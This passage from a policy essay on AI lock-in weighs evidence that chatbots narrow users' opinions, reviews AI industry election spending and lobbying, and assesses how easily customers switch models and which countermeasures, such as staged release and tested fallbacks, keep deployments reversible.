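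The third test used WildChat, a collection of messages from 167,062 people who used OpenAI's models through another website. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. If the feedback loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a newly trained version replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three updates they could study.

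The rest of the evidence is less consistent. Over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, all six measures suggested a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not among them.

To show lock-in, researchers would have to find false beliefs that people kept after being given good evidence against them. Even a clear fall in the variety of users' messages wouldn't be enough, because users might raise fewer subjects once they have learned what a chatbot is good at, and varied messages can be full of false beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say AI companies are well placed to run randomised experiments on their own users.

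If the hypothesis is right, the effect would undermine the review before a sunset vote, because legislators and voters would be judging an AI system with opinions they had partly got from it. Withdrawing the model wouldn't change those opinions back. The hypothesis deserves research, but the evidence is still too weak to justify an expiry date.

### Lobbying and election spending

A company that profits from a deployment can spend some of the profit defending it, a form of the policy feedback that Pierson described. AI companies and their investors have begun to do this. Leading the Future is a *super PAC*, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. NOTUS reported that it and affiliated groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

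Not all of the industry's money goes to groups that favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival group that supports safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). By late June 2026, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, compared with $22 million by the other side, according to figures cited by Fortune (2026).

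Fortune concluded that AI companies got very little for their money across 35 elections in the primaries. In one North Carolina race, $1.6 million from Public First probably helped Representative Valerie Foushee, who finished the night about 1,000 votes ahead. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the spending also made AI a more visible issue for voters, which could easily work against the donors. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) still found no candidates clearly winning or losing because of AI.

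Public totals of political spending on AI are incomplete. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in spending by the Leading the Future network's super PACs, but the network also includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Direct lobbying costs much less than elections. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, but neither figure includes its lobbying in the states, which have passed most American AI laws.

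By June, AI super PACs had spent about $1 for every $60,000 that the five technology companies have since committed to spend. Companies could afford to spend far more on politics if they thought an expiring rule threatened those investments. Their money would probably be more effective at blocking the renewal of a safety requirement than at winning a vote to extend a preemption. Hardly any AI laws have come up for renewal so far, and there is no good evidence that political money has decided such a vote.

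### Why lock-in to a single model is weak

Most of these pressures are much weaker for a single hosted model than for AI in general, partly because prices keep falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company paying $130,000 a year for a model could, one year later, get similar performance for about $10,000 a year. If switching to the new model cost $50,000, the savings would cover it in five months.

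Some developers do switch models quickly. Lambert and Brand looked at OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the text processed by that month's ten most-used open models there. A year later their share was zero, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares. These figures overstate how easily most customers can switch. Some people were probably still using Llama models that had dropped out of the top ten, and OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy. A hospital that needs fresh approval for each model would take much longer to switch.

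Short model lifespans also make deployments easier to reverse. Companies such as Anthropic retire most models after about a year, so customers have to keep their software reasonably easy to move to another model, though some users remain attached to a model like GPT-4o.

But the programmers who left Llama moved to other AI models, and total downloads of open models rose sixfold in about the same period. A regulator who withdraws one faulty model can therefore expect its users to find another quickly. Competition between models doesn't make it easier for a legislature to end a whole use of AI, such as automated hiring decisions. Lower prices create new dependence on AI, because they make it worthwhile for tasks where it used to be too expensive.

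### Countermeasures

Most countermeasures are easier to take before a deployment than after it. The main one for open weights is *staged release*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of ways to release a model, from keeping it entirely private, to offering access by API, to letting anyone download it. A developer can start with hosted access and release the weights some months later if it has found no serious fault. Microsoft could have withdrawn WizardLM-2 completely if it had begun that way. Staging delays researchers who need the weights, and it can't help with faults that appear after the weights are released.

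Organisations that depend on a model can keep a tested fallback, such as an older version or another company's model, and practise switching to it. Portability makes switching easier. A customer that keeps its own copies of its test cases and training examples can try a replacement the day it needs one. If only the provider has them, the customer may lose them along with the model.

*Retained manual capacity* means keeping enough people who can do the work without AI. Some continued practice may not be enough to maintain their skills. In the Polish study, doctors still performed about 34 colonoscopies each without AI in three months, but their results got worse. Hospitals should therefore measure unassisted performance instead of assuming that it holds up.

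Countermeasures against financial and political lock-in are less developed. Companies could negotiate break clauses that let them leave a lease early if a law changes, though landlords would charge for the risk. A legislature could have someone other than the affected companies evaluate a rule before the renewal vote and require witnesses to disclose who pays them. These two measures would make political pressure easier to see but probably wouldn't remove it.

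| Form of lock-in | What it mainly defeats | Countermeasure | Evidence for the countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of open weights | Rollback and suspension | Staged release | Cases only: OpenAI could replace its hosted GPT-4o update within a day, but Microsoft couldn't recall WizardLM-2 |
| Lost skills | Suspension and expiring permissions | Retained manual capacity, with regular tests | Mixed: unassisted work didn't prevent a decline in Poland, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss |
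| Leases and data centres | Expiring permissions | Break clauses and shorter leases | No direct test |
| Dependence on AI for a task | Suspension and expiring permissions | Tested fallback | Cases only: many Fable 5 customers could switch to Opus 4.8 |
| Dependence on one provider | Suspension and retirement | Portability | Moderate: Lambert and Brand show fast switching, but among unusually mobile customers |
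| Shared false beliefs | Review before a sunset vote | Randomised tests of how models affect users' opinions | None yet, and Qiu and colleagues have not established the problem itself |
| Lobbying and election spending | Expiry and fast repeal | Independent evaluation and disclosure of funding | No direct test on AI laws |
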